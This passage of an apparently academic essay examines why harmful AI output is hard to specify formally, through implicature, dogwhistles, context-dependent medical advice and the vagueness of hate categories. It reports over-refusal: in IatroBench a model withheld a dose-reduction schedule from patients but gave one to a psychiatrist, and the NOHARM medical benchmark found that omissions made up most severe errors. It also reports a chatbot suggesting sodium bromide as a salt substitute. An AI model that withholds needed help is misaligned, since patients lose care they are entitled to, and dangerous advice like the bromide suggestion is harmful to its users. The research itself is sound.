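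Prior beliefs matter just as much. With the original two utterances, if the pragmatic listener initially thinks it 90% likely that everyone recovered, hearing "some" leaves them giving "some but not all" a probability of only 19%. If the forbidden claim were that not everyone recovered and the threshold were 1/2, the rule would forbid the doctor's sentence for the first listener but permit it for this one.

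The listener is also idealised, someone who calculates probabilities perfectly and assumes that the speaker wants to inform. Raising α from 1 to 4 raises the probability of "some but not all" from 3/4 to 17/18, and the sentence doesn't determine which value of α is right. Real readers may not reason about alternatives at all. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* points out that people who hear that a film is starting can conclude that it isn't finishing just from knowing how films work.

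For the reference letter, the alternatives would include everything the teacher could have written about the pupil. The priors would include how many applicants are weak and how frank referees in that field usually are. Both are needed to determine what the letter conveys, which is separate from how the committee reacts, such as whether it rejects the candidate.

### Codes known only to a group

Euphemisms work differently, because "passed away" means "died" by convention. A dictionary can list that meaning, and nobody has to work it out from the maxims. A dogwhistle has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning by a convention known only to a particular group. For example, "cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. If challenged, the speaker can claim to have meant only the ordinary meaning. Some dogwhistles aren't hateful, as when an American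 politician says "wonder-working power" to signal to evangelical Christians that the speaker is one of them.

A dogwhistle resembles a recoding with a short key and is easy to describe formally. One could give each word a separate meaning for each community, so that a text has several contents, and forbid the text if any of them is forbidden. This requires a complete list of communities and meanings, and a way to determine which meaning applies in a given text.

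Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled what was then the largest list of dogwhistles, with 340 English examples, mostly from the United States. Each entry has an explanation, a source and at least one real example of use. They used the list to test GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI. Given a term and no further help, GPT-3 produced the covert meaning in 8.5% of its outputs. This rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined "dogwhistle" and asked what the term "secretly" means. When asked to name dogwhistles, GPT-3 produced 153 of the 340. It named 69.4% of those used in formal or offline settings, but only 12.9% of those from informal online settings.

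They also tested Perspective API, a widely used program from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a text is. They filled the gaps in 237 hateful sentence templates with slurs, dogwhistles or ordinary group names to make 7,665 sentences. On average, the sentences with dogwhistles were rated less toxic than those with ordinary group names.

Perspective's score estimates the probability that a reader would perceive a text as toxic. Since most readers don't know the code, a somewhat lower score may be accurate for them, but it is wrong for readers who do and for the people the code targets. So a specification has to name the reader before anyone can determine whether the score is a mistake.

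Adding every dogwhistle to a list of forbidden words would catch these sentences, but it would also block a lot of harmless text. "Cosmopolitan", for example, is also the name of a cocktail. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most of their terms, such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", have innocent meanings that may be more common than the covert ones. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of social media in which up to 76% of the posts that keywords flagged as hate speech were false positives, mostly offensive but not hateful.

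### Why a glossary goes out of date

A dogwhistle works only while outsiders don't recognise it. Once enough of them do, the speaker can't plausibly deny the covert meaning, and the group has a reason to stop using it. In the 1988 US presidential election, a television advertisement supporting George Bush featured Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed a rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called it a racist appeal. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked who used his name in Congress. Judging by their voting records, the members who used it in 1988 were extremely conservative on average, but the average quickly became more liberal, presumably because opponents were citing the advertisement. A glossary that listed Horton's name as a dogwhistle without giving a date would therefore flag those opponents as well.

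New codes also keep appearing, so the researchers call their glossary an attempt to document a "moving target" and invite the public to submit new entries. Publishing an entry may speed up the turnover, because it tells outsiders what the code means.

Franzese and colleagues study everyday words that acquire a derogatory sense but keep their old one, such as "snowflake". They combined nine existing lists of offensive words, with 21,263 entries, and filtered them down to 19 words with 117 recorded senses, 44 of them derogatory. To be included, a word needed a sense that Wiktionary, an online dictionary written by volunteers, already marked as derogatory. This suits research on the history of words, but it excludes any code too new to have been recorded. Trained classifiers also become outdated. Franzese and colleagues cite research in which the F1 scores of hate speech classifiers fell by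 more than 10 to 15 per cent on texts written long before or after their training data.

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a list of dogwhistles could be extended automatically. Programs were given some known dogwhistles and a large collection of social media posts to search for others. Existing methods scored roughly 5 out of 100 or less on a combined measure of precision and recall, even though every post in one of the three collections used contained a dogwhistle. The paper's own method, which uses a language model to examine posts similar to the known examples, raised scores by 2 to 20 points. But an answer counted as correct only if it was on a reference list, so a program would have lost points for finding a new dogwhistle that wasn't on it.

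*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a description of the general ways people encode meanings, rather than a list of terms. In tests on 2,000 hand-annotated posts from TikTok and Bluesky, all three models detected coded language better with this description in the prompt than with any of four earlier classifications or with none. General mechanisms probably change more slowly than individual words, so the approach may last longer than a glossary. However, a description of how a code could work doesn't determine whether a particular post contains one.

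Other recent results are mixed. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) asked models whether Chinese online reviews contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, Gemini-2.5-Flash caught the most coded reviews and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, so the best choice depends on which errors matter more. In an example from *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini took a coded name for a group literally, so it explained a French post as an ordinary price comparison. A human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake, so the labels used to train and test such detectors can be wrong in the same way.

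### Letting a model judge the hint

Large models can be very good at recognising what people imply. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with human readers on prompts written for the study. On prompts that hinted at a feeling or an opinion, GPT-4's interpretations matched the distribution of human answers with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. Smaller models matched less well.

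Natural conversation is harder. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, each with a later remark that cancels or weakens it. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers play golf near home, until one of them adds that the house is taking up their time. The table gives the percentage of implicatures that readers and models recognised, and the percentage where they also lowered their confidence after the later remark.

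| | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, invented two-line dialogues | 81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 91 |
| Recognised, real telephone conversations | 60 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 78 |
| Recognised and updated, invented dialogues | 76 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) | 90 |
| Recognised and updated, real conversations | 40 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) | 72 |

Every model except Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance at recognising the implicatures in real conversations. The implied claim was always true, so these models usually answered "false" when they should have answered "true". A filter that made the same error would let implied content through. The human figures are only roughly comparable, because people rated how likely each claim was on a seven-point scale, whereas the models chose between "true" and "false". The test also included only 50 real conversations.

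High scores can be misleading too. On sentences with "some", two models correctly inferred "not all" every time, even without seeing the sentence. They had presumably learned that "not all" claims are usually true, which is a prior belief in the Rational Speech Act model. Relying on that prior would fail in the unusual case where everyone recovered and the doctor said "some".

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the question the same and varies the situation. A timid guest who asks the host "Don't you feel cold?" beside an open window probably wants the window closed, but in another situation the question could be a rebuke. On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 chose the same reading as most people 67% of the time, compared with 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for GPT-5 and an average of 88% for individual people. The researchers picked many of these items because models and people had disagreed about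 them, so the gap would be smaller on typical questions.

The models often inferred too much. When an older sibling offered to carry the younger one's heavy shopping, one model took the offer to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself". A filter with this tendency would block kind remarks as insults.

Newer models may well do better on all these tests, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model that understands hints makes a formula unnecessary. In practice, a good classifier that sees both the job advertisement and the letter is probably the best tool for catching letters like Grice's. But it wouldn't provide a written specification, because the rule would be whatever the classifier accepts, and there is no independent definition to compare it with. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which makes the test cleaner but removes the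 cases where a definition would be most useful.

As a compromise, a language model could propose the alternatives and prior probabilities, and the Rational Speech Act equations would give the implicature. People could inspect the inputs, and a proof could cover the calculation. But in the doctor's case, adding one phrase to the list of alternatives removed the implicature, so a proof that a text implies nothing forbidden would be only as reliable as the model's list of what else the speaker might have said.

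## Harmful medical advice and dependence on context

"Take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol up to four times a day" is standard advice for a healthy adult, but some other people would overdose if they followed it.

| Who follows the advice | Paracetamol per day (mg) | Usual daily limit (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult who takes nothing else | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The same adult, who also drinks four sachets of a cold remedy with 1,000 mg in each | 8,000 | 4,000 |
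| A toddler who weighs 12 kg | 4,000 | 720 |

The toddler's limit assumes four doses of 15 mg per kilogram. The time since the last dose also matters. "You can take two tablets now" is right for an adult whose last dose was at breakfast, but wrong if the same adult took two tablets ten minutes ago.

A specification therefore has to classify a text *y* together with a patient *q* and a time *t*. For paracetamol, part of this relation is easy to write down:

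> D(*y*) + O(*q*, *t*) ≤ M(*q*, *t*)

The text determines the daily amount it recommends, D, but not the amount the patient already gets from other products, O, or the patient's limit, M.

The specification could again be a plain set of strings if it permitted only texts that are safe for every patient at every time. That would exclude the sentence about two tablets, but perhaps not a leaflet that gives the same advice only for adults and warns against taking other products containing paracetamol. Readers of the leaflet have to supply the facts about the patient themselves. This works reasonably well for a common drug with a few well-known risks, but much less well for a patient with three diseases and eight prescriptions.

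Some advice is bad for almost anyone. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide on its advice and was hospitalized with hallucinations and paranoia. A specification would not need to refer to the patient to forbid recommending sodium bromide as a food.

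### What context contributes to meaning

In *Demonstratives* (1989), the philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a sentence's character from its content. The character is the rule that competent speakers know, for example that "you" refers to the person addressed and "now" to the time of speaking. The content is what the sentence claims in a particular context. Formally, a character is a function from contexts to contents, and a content is a function from possible circumstances to "true" or "false".

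If a doctor tells Ann at noon "You can safely take two tablets now", the content is that Ann can safely take two tablets at noon. If Ann then says "I can safely take two tablets now", her sentence has the same content but a different character. On this account context matters twice, first because it determines which patient and time the sentence is about, and then because the facts about that patient determine whether the claim is true. A chatbot's software can often identify the patient and time from the user's account and a clock, although a parent may be asking about a child. Determining whether the claim is true requires medical information.

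John Searle and Charles Travis argue that context affects far more than words like "you" and "now". Searle points out that "cut the grass" asks for mowing and "cut the cake" asks for slicing, although "cut" doesn't seem ambiguous. In Travis's example, Pia paints the russet leaves of her maple green. "The leaves are green" is true if she says it to a photographer who wants green leaves, but false if she says it to a botanist studying the chemistry of green leaves. If Searle and Travis are right, a parser can't derive truth conditions from word meanings and a short list of facts about who is speaking to whom alone.

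Medical conversations contain many words whose meaning depends on context. Suppose a man who has been drinking a cold remedy all day says, "I'm not taking any medicines." That may be true as an answer to a neighbour who wonders whether he has a chronic illness. But it is false as an answer to a pharmacist who is about to recommend paracetamol, and dangerous because the cold remedy may already contain it.

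Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore defend a minimalist reply in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They accept only a short list of context-sensitive expressions, and one of their tests is whether a speaker's words can be reused to report what she said. Anyone can report Pia's remark as "Pia said that the leaves are green", whatever the purpose of the new conversation. This fails for "I", because "Pia said that I am ill" reports a claim about the person reporting. They also argue that if every word shifted with context, people could hardly understand sentences from contexts they know little about, yet doctors do this when they read a colleague's notes. In their view, each sentence has a minimal content that stays the same, and speakers use it to assert many further things that vary.

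Minimalism gives a checker only limited help. It lets the checker translate the man's sentence into a single formula, meaning that he takes no medicines. Cappelen and Lepore don't think semantics has to explain which things are medicines, but the checker has to decide whether the cold remedy is one. On their view, what the man communicated to the pharmacist also varies with context. So with or without minimalism, the checker needs to know why someone asked about medicines.

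### Criteria for a single conversation

Researchers specify good medical answers one context at a time. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages and have about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

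Each criterion describes something an answer might do and carries a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A grader decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the points earned, divided by the largest possible sum. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the criteria are:

- asks for the child's weight (+8)
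- warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol (+4)
- recommends an adult dose (−10)

An answer that asks for the weight but doesn't mention cold remedies scores 8/12, or 67%. One that mentions cold remedies and recommends an adult dose scores (4 − 10)/12, or −50%.

This approach handles context by giving each conversation its own specification, but 5,000 lists of criteria don't provide a rule for a new one. The criteria are in English, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether an answer meets them, so each list is a Level 2 specification on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues.

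Physicians checked some of these decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of their judgements, usually two for each answer-criterion pair. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Depending on the topic, they agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

Part of the disagreement comes from missing context. When a question left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when it had neither problem. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. The physicians disagreed most often, in 30% of pairings, on criteria about whether the chatbot should have sought more context. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so complete patient records wouldn't make physicians unanimous.

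The country can be part of the context too. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan, with clinicians reviewing the changes. Two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed with an F1 of 0.756, similar to the English figures.

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, a harder version for clinicians' own questions. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI wrote the test, so its own product's lead needs independent confirmation.

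### Severe harm in NOHARM

HealthBench awards points for many qualities besides safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures potential harm to the patient more directly. It uses 100 cases in ten specialties, each with ten variants. The cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, rewritten to protect the patients' privacy.

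For these cases the researchers collected 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug at a given dose. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a good answer should recommend the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A score of 3 or less means recommending it is a harm of commission. An error counted as severe only if the action scored 1 or 9 and all three physicians agreed. For a simple urinary infection, a good answer would recommend a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, but not opioids.

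In the mid-2026 revision of the paper, 20 language models and four medical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In the first version, which covered 31 models, omissions made up 76.6% of all errors.

These are not rates of injury, because the researchers assume that a doctor follows the answer as if it were complete. Many of the omitted actions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well add unprompted. The automatic grader also tended to count an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Matching text to a list of concrete actions may be much easier than rating it in the abstract. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which has a panel of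 models score medical answers for harm, cites a study in which different models' absolute scores agreed barely better than chance.

The variants test whether a system ignores details that don't matter. Specialists changed each case in ways that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as adding to the medical history. Every model did worse on the variants. The result of applying a medical specification must stay the same after such changes but still depend on a single word about a past cancer. No general rule separates the details that matter from those that don't.

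A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* tests the second requirement with pairs of patients. The Russian news report *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) gives the example of back pain. A young man who has been lifting furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new pain at night may. Across 4,050 answers, six commercial models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% and withheld necessary care in 0.6%. Omissions were rare, unlike in NOHARM, probably because each question asked about one named test or treatment, so a model couldn't easily leave it out of the answer.

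The choice of test affects rankings too. Wu and colleagues found that medical search tools outperformed general models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes an NYU Langone study in which three general models outperformed two medical tools. The systems and questions differed, so both results may be correct.

### When the fault is a missing sentence

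Defining harm as forbidden content can't capture harmful omissions. A filter can in principle find the words that convey a dangerous recommendation, but there are no words to find when a text fails to tell a patient with a sudden severe headache to go to hospital. The same text may be a good answer for somebody with a mild headache.

A search for forbidden content finds nothing in a blank response, but giving no advice can still harm a patient. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical system that never recommends anything and found that it could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model they tested.

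Omission also undermines the usual definition of a filter. Glukhov and colleagues' filter can replace a forbidden text with a refusal, which works only if a refusal is always permissible. If some patients need an answer, the set of texts that are safe for every patient at every time could well be empty. A filter would then have to write a better answer for the particular patient, which is much harder than blocking a bad one.

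*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and ten days of pills are left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus refused to provide one in all five graded responses, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it provided a schedule in all five.

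Ten days is too short for a safe reduction, so the example doesn't show that a bare schedule would have been right. Gringras also wrote the scenarios to create a conflict between caution and helpfulness, so they aren't typical questions. Across 22 such pairs, all five models he could compare left more out of their answers to patients than out of their answers to doctors, but the size of the gap depended on the grader. Opus graded its own answers in the main evaluation, and its gap nearly disappeared when an independent judge scored them.

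The two graders hardly agreed on what counts as an omission. Of 551 responses in which the main evaluation found harm by omission, the independent judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave 477 a score of zero. Gringras blames the judge's written instructions, which allow at most 1 point out of 4 for a refusal that refers the user to usable help. Two physicians who followed the same instructions agreed with the judge about as well as they did with each other. The fault is therefore in the specification, and a more capable grader would make the same mistake.

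More recent models still appear to leave out more than they get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes MLCR-AA, a test that scores accuracy and completeness separately. The best accuracy score is 98.9% (GPT-6.2 Sol), and the best completeness score is 64.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

### Doses, interactions and computable guidelines

Much of what pharmacists check is already formal. A dose limit is an inequality, and a list of dangerous drug interactions is a set of pairs. Health informaticians also write computable guidelines, which are medical recommendations that a program can run. The back pain example could become a rule to consider a scan if the patient has a history of cancer and new pain at night.

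Some required sentences can be formalised in the same way, for example:

> If *q* has a sudden severe headache at *t*, then *y* tells *q* to seek emergency care.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, lists missing emergency warnings of this kind as a type of failure. But proving that nothing important is missing would require a complete list of such rules. For NOHARM's 100 cases, eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, and physicians reviewed and rated the 4,249 that remained after merging. Nobody has a program that produces such a list for a new patient and guarantees that it is complete.

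Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a developer's report on its own test of how models triage patients, shows both the promise and the limits of written rules. The earlier answer key was wrong for 37 of the 142 cases that reviewers could decide. Cortico replaced it with rules that label cases from each patient's details, cite a source, and leave uncertain cases unlabeled. On a first batch of 250 new cases, the rules failed three criteria set in advance. The developers then excluded the group of cases that had caused most of the problems and tested another 250, and the rules' labels matched the reviewers' on 96.6%. On a further 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, while the much older Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, lower than the score for sending every patient for urgent care.

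To check the paracetamol inequality, a program must extract the dose and frequency from the chatbot's answer. It also needs the patient's age, weight, any liver disease, time of last dose and other products from the rest of the conversation. It must know which brand names contain paracetamol. A language model would normally do this, and any proof would hold only for the values it extracted. If the man with the cold remedy says he takes no medicines, the program will set O to zero and approve an overdose.

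Often the conversation leaves out a value, such as the patient's weight. A sound check can then pass an answer only if it is safe for every value that fits the conversation, so it would reject most answers that simply state a dose. Amazon's checker would instead return Satisfiable, and the difference between its safe and unsafe scenarios suggests what the chatbot should ask.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at asking for relevant context. But no check can list every relevant question in advance, and even experts may lack the facts they need. Specialists had to adjust the recommendations or add missing details in 61% of the NOHARM cases before approving them.

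### The diagnosis agent

Dalrymple and colleagues require their medical diagnosis agent to diagnose diseases precisely from the presenting symptoms, give insight into their causes, and recommend precise and effective treatment.

Symptoms alone don't determine a diagnosis, as the two patients with back pain show. Giving the agent the whole medical record helps, but several diseases may still fit the record. Even the best agent will then sometimes be wrong if it must name one disease. A provable requirement would have to concern probabilities, which the framework allows. For example, the requirement could be that patients have the disease in 90% of the cases where the agent reports 90% confidence.

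The specification must also define "effective". A treatment that helps most patients can harm the one asking, so the specification needs a minimum probability of benefit, calculated from the world model, and a way to weigh benefits against side effects. Experts may disagree about either. Models in the *Annals* study differed sharply over ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules, on which two American medical societies give conflicting advice. One model recommended unnecessary tests in under 10% of the disputed situations and another in 80%. A proof of compliance would have to specify which society's guideline it uses.

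Read literally, the specification also doesn't require the agent to arrange follow-up or explain when to seek urgent help. An agent could satisfy it and still make the kind of error most common in NOHARM.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch the example briefly, and their framework includes ways to narrow it. They note that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification demands, so a check on paracetamol could use a table of dose limits instead of a model of the liver. They also recommend specifying safety for a whole system when its parts are hard to formalise. A hospital could allow the agent to prescribe only through structured orders and have a program compare each order with the patient's record before it reaches the pharmacy, much as Sankar and colleagues check an agent's tool calls. The hospital could then prove that no order exceeds a dose limit, provided the record is accurate.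 This wouldn't cover a patient at home, who can follow a chatbot's advice using medicine they already have.

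## Vague harm categories and annotators who disagree

People who agree on what a text means, who wrote it and who will read it may still disagree about whether it is hateful. No measurement settles that question, whereas a pharmacist can settle whether a prescription exceeds a dose limit because the limit is a number.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes share some features with cars and lack others, so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. Hart says that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. Learning more about roller skates doesn't settle whether they count as vehicles. Someone has to decide, and Hart concludes that the decision "cannot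 be a matter of logical deduction". A proof is a logical deduction, so a prover can't settle a penumbral case until someone replaces the vague word with a precise one.

Psychologists have since asked people what counts as a vehicle. Égré (2026) reports in the encyclopedia article *Vagueness* that cars clearly count, but people disagree about elevators, and the same person may answer inconsistently.

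### From criticism to hatred in small steps

Imagine a platform that forbids hateful text about groups, and these posts about the people of an invented island:

- The islanders' council wasted the harbour money.
- Islanders waste any money they get.
- Most islanders are thieves.
- Islanders are born thieves, and shops should refuse to serve them.
- Islanders are vermin.

Nearly everyone would call the first post criticism and the last one hatred. One can make the steps between them as small as one likes. Take the sentence "*n* in every 100 islanders are thieves", posted without any evidence, and let *n* run from 1 to 100. Three statements about this series all seem true:

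1. The sentence is not hateful when *n* is 1.
2. If it is not hateful for some number, adding one more islander doesn't make it hateful.
3. It is hateful when *n* is 100.

But applying statement 2 ninety-nine times to statement 1 contradicts statement 3. This is the sorites paradox, which the ancient Greeks posed about heaps of grain. Statement 2 is the obvious one to reject, but in classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that some exact number separates acceptable sentences from hateful ones. If a specification puts the line at 37, its author has to explain why 36 is different, and nothing about hatred explains that.

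Features other than the number also matter, such as how insulting a post's words are, whether it calls for action against the group and whether it offers evidence. Égré points out that people who use a vague word with several dimensions have to choose which features count and how to weigh them, as well as where to put the threshold.

An author can stipulate a boundary for a vague category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* compares this with using "child" for anyone under eighteen. Such a speaker departs from the ordinary meaning for a special purpose, and other people can judge the choice by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves, but not by whether it is true. A theorem about hatred defined this way is a theorem about the stipulated category, and validation is needed to check whether that category is close enough to what people mean by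 "hatred".

### What three theories of vagueness would forbid

In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists supervaluationism, the degree theory of truth and the epistemic theory among the most popular accounts of vague words. Each suggests a different specification.

Supervaluationists consider all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise, which they call precisifications or sharpenings. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "hateful" run from 20 to 70 in the series. Sentences from 70 upwards are then hateful, those below 20 are not, and those in between are borderline. A specification that forbids only what is hateful on every acceptable sharpening would permit "69 in every 100 islanders are thieves". A cautious developer could instead use a conservative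 predicate that forbids whatever is hateful on at least one acceptable sharpening, which would block everything from 20 upwards. Supervaluationism describes the borderline cases, but it doesn't determine whether a filter should block them.

This approach keeps all the theorems of classical logic but gives up some rules of inference, including proof by contradiction. A prover can avoid this problem by checking each sharpening separately, since each one is precise. More oddly, the approach counts "there is an exact cut-off" as true because every sharpening has one, even though no particular number is the cut-off in all of them.

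On the degree theory, a sentence can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If hatefulness rises steadily across the series from 0 at 20 islanders to 1 at 70, the sentence about 45 islanders is hateful to degree 0.5. A specification could forbid everything above a chosen degree. In practice this looks much like a classifier with a score and a threshold, and Égré notes that where to set such a threshold depends partly on the advantages and disadvantages of each verdict.

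The rules for combining degrees of truth can give implausible results. In the usual version, "A or B" has the higher of the two degrees. Suppose a policy bans text that is "hateful or harassing", and a text is so close to the border between the two that everyone agrees it is one or the other, but not which. If each description is true to degree 0.5, so is "hateful or harassing", and a filter with a threshold of 0.6 lets the text through. Supervaluationism more sensibly counts the text as a violation, because every acceptable sharpening of the terms puts it in one category or the other.

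Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, keep classical logic and accept that there is an exact line, perhaps at 37. Williamson thinks the way many speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but how it does so is as hard to trace as long-term weather. People also can't know which side of the line a very close case falls on, because knowledge requires a margin for error and a tiny difference would have made their belief false. Many philosophers find it incredible that loose usage could fix such a precise number. If epistemicists are right, the set *P* of permitted strings exists, but nobody can write it down.

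A developer who accepts epistemicism can still know that the line is somewhere above 20 and block everything from 20 upwards. A cautious supervaluationist would build the same filter. Which theory is correct may therefore matter less for a filter than which error the developer most wants to avoid.

All of this assumed that the acceptable cut-offs run from exactly 20 to exactly 70. But if 20 is acceptable, it is hard to see why 19 isn't. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and the encyclopedia illustrates it with twilight, which is the borderline between day and night but has no exact beginning. Adding another category for borderline cases of twilight doesn't help, because that category has no exact beginning either. Some philosophers consider the higher orders an illusion and observe that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases, but even if they are right, a formal specification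 needs an exact set of sharpenings.

A cautious filter handles this better than one that tries to match the meaning of "hateful". Its threshold can be anywhere in the region that everyone considers acceptable, such as at 5, without affecting safety. But it blocks more text that is harmless, possibly including an accurate crime statistic about 6 islanders in 100.

### Disagreement that more raters would not remove

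Companies that train classifiers often treat disagreement between annotators as measurement error. They assume that every text has a correct label, that annotators sometimes get it wrong, and that a majority vote among enough annotators will find it. If 70 out of 100 annotators call a text hateful, these companies label it hateful and treat the other 30 answers as mistakes.

Differences between groups don't fit this picture well. Carelessness should be about equally common among islanders and everyone else, so if 95% of islanders but only 60% of other people called a text hateful, carelessness alone wouldn't explain the gap. A majority vote would hide it. People also differ in this way over ordinary vague words. Égré cites research in which judges' own age affected who they counted as "old", and their own height partly affected who they counted as "tall".

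*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of 1,340 chatbot conversations for studying how people differ in their judgements of safety. It has over 2.5 million safety ratings, or nearly 1,900 per conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the raters came from a demographically balanced pool and judged several aspects of safety, including harm, bias and misinformation. The dataset's creators regard differences between raters as diversity rather than bias.

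They used statistical models to relate disagreement to the raters' demographics. But they caution that researchers still need to distinguish disagreement that reflects sincere beliefs from disagreement caused by rater error, poorly designed tasks or low-quality items. Asking raters the same question twice would help, since someone who changes their answer was probably not expressing a firm belief.

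In studies from 2026, physicians still often disagreed when grading HealthBench answers, as did the annotators of borderline answers in Zhao and colleagues' test. The classifiers in that test also disagreed. BabelGuard caught 25 percentage points more of the violating answers than PolyGuard-Qwen did, so the two must have given different verdicts on at least a quarter of them. Vagueness could explain this, but so could the fact that only BabelGuard had the relevant rule.

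### Hate in two taxonomies

People and classifiers also apply a category as it is worded. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) collects definitions from several hazard lists. It describes the hate category in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, as "unacceptable responses concerning hate". The nearest category in Perspective API is identity attack, defined as "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity".

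The AILuminate line defines neither "unacceptable" nor "hate", so evaluators presumably need longer instructions to apply it. Perspective's definition does give a feature to look for, that the comment targets a person because of their identity, but it is also broader because it includes comments that are merely negative. "Islanders are always late" is negative and about identity, but few people would call it hate. The complaint about the council and the harbour money probably falls outside both categories, since it objects to what the council did. It is less clear whether "someone" in Perspective's definition covers a whole group when a comment mentions no individual.

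Perspective also has a broader toxicity category, defined partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Applying that definition requires predicting how readers will react as well as interpreting the text.

A classifier that follows one of these definitions perfectly could therefore look inaccurate when researchers score it against the other.

### Giving each sharpening a weight

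More precise definitions of harm don't necessarily agree either. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) counts over 29 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the draft of the European Union's AI Act and says that harm has proved difficult to define appropriately. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides the formal definitions into counterfactual accounts, under which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and causal accounts, under which the decision must be a cause of harm.

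Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case where two such definitions give different results. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on a simple counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues instead compare the outcome with a default, much as Dalrymple and colleagues do. If the default is that Robin has no golf clubs, he is no worse off than the default, so Batman has not harmed him. The two definitions can also give different results when a chatbot doesn't mention a cheaper drug that would have worked equally well. Both definitions are exact, so exactness is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

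A developer who can't choose between sharpenings could keep several and give each a weight, since the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows a probability distribution over specifications. Take three possible rules for hateful text:

- Accusation, with weight 0.5: forbid text that attributes crimes or moral faults to most members of a group.
- Mistreatment, with weight 0.3: forbid text that calls for treating a group badly.
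- Insult, with weight 0.2: forbid text that insults a group.

The violation probability of a text is the sum of the weights of the rules that forbid it.

| Text | Accusation (0.5) | Mistreatment (0.3) | Insult (0.2) | Violation probability |
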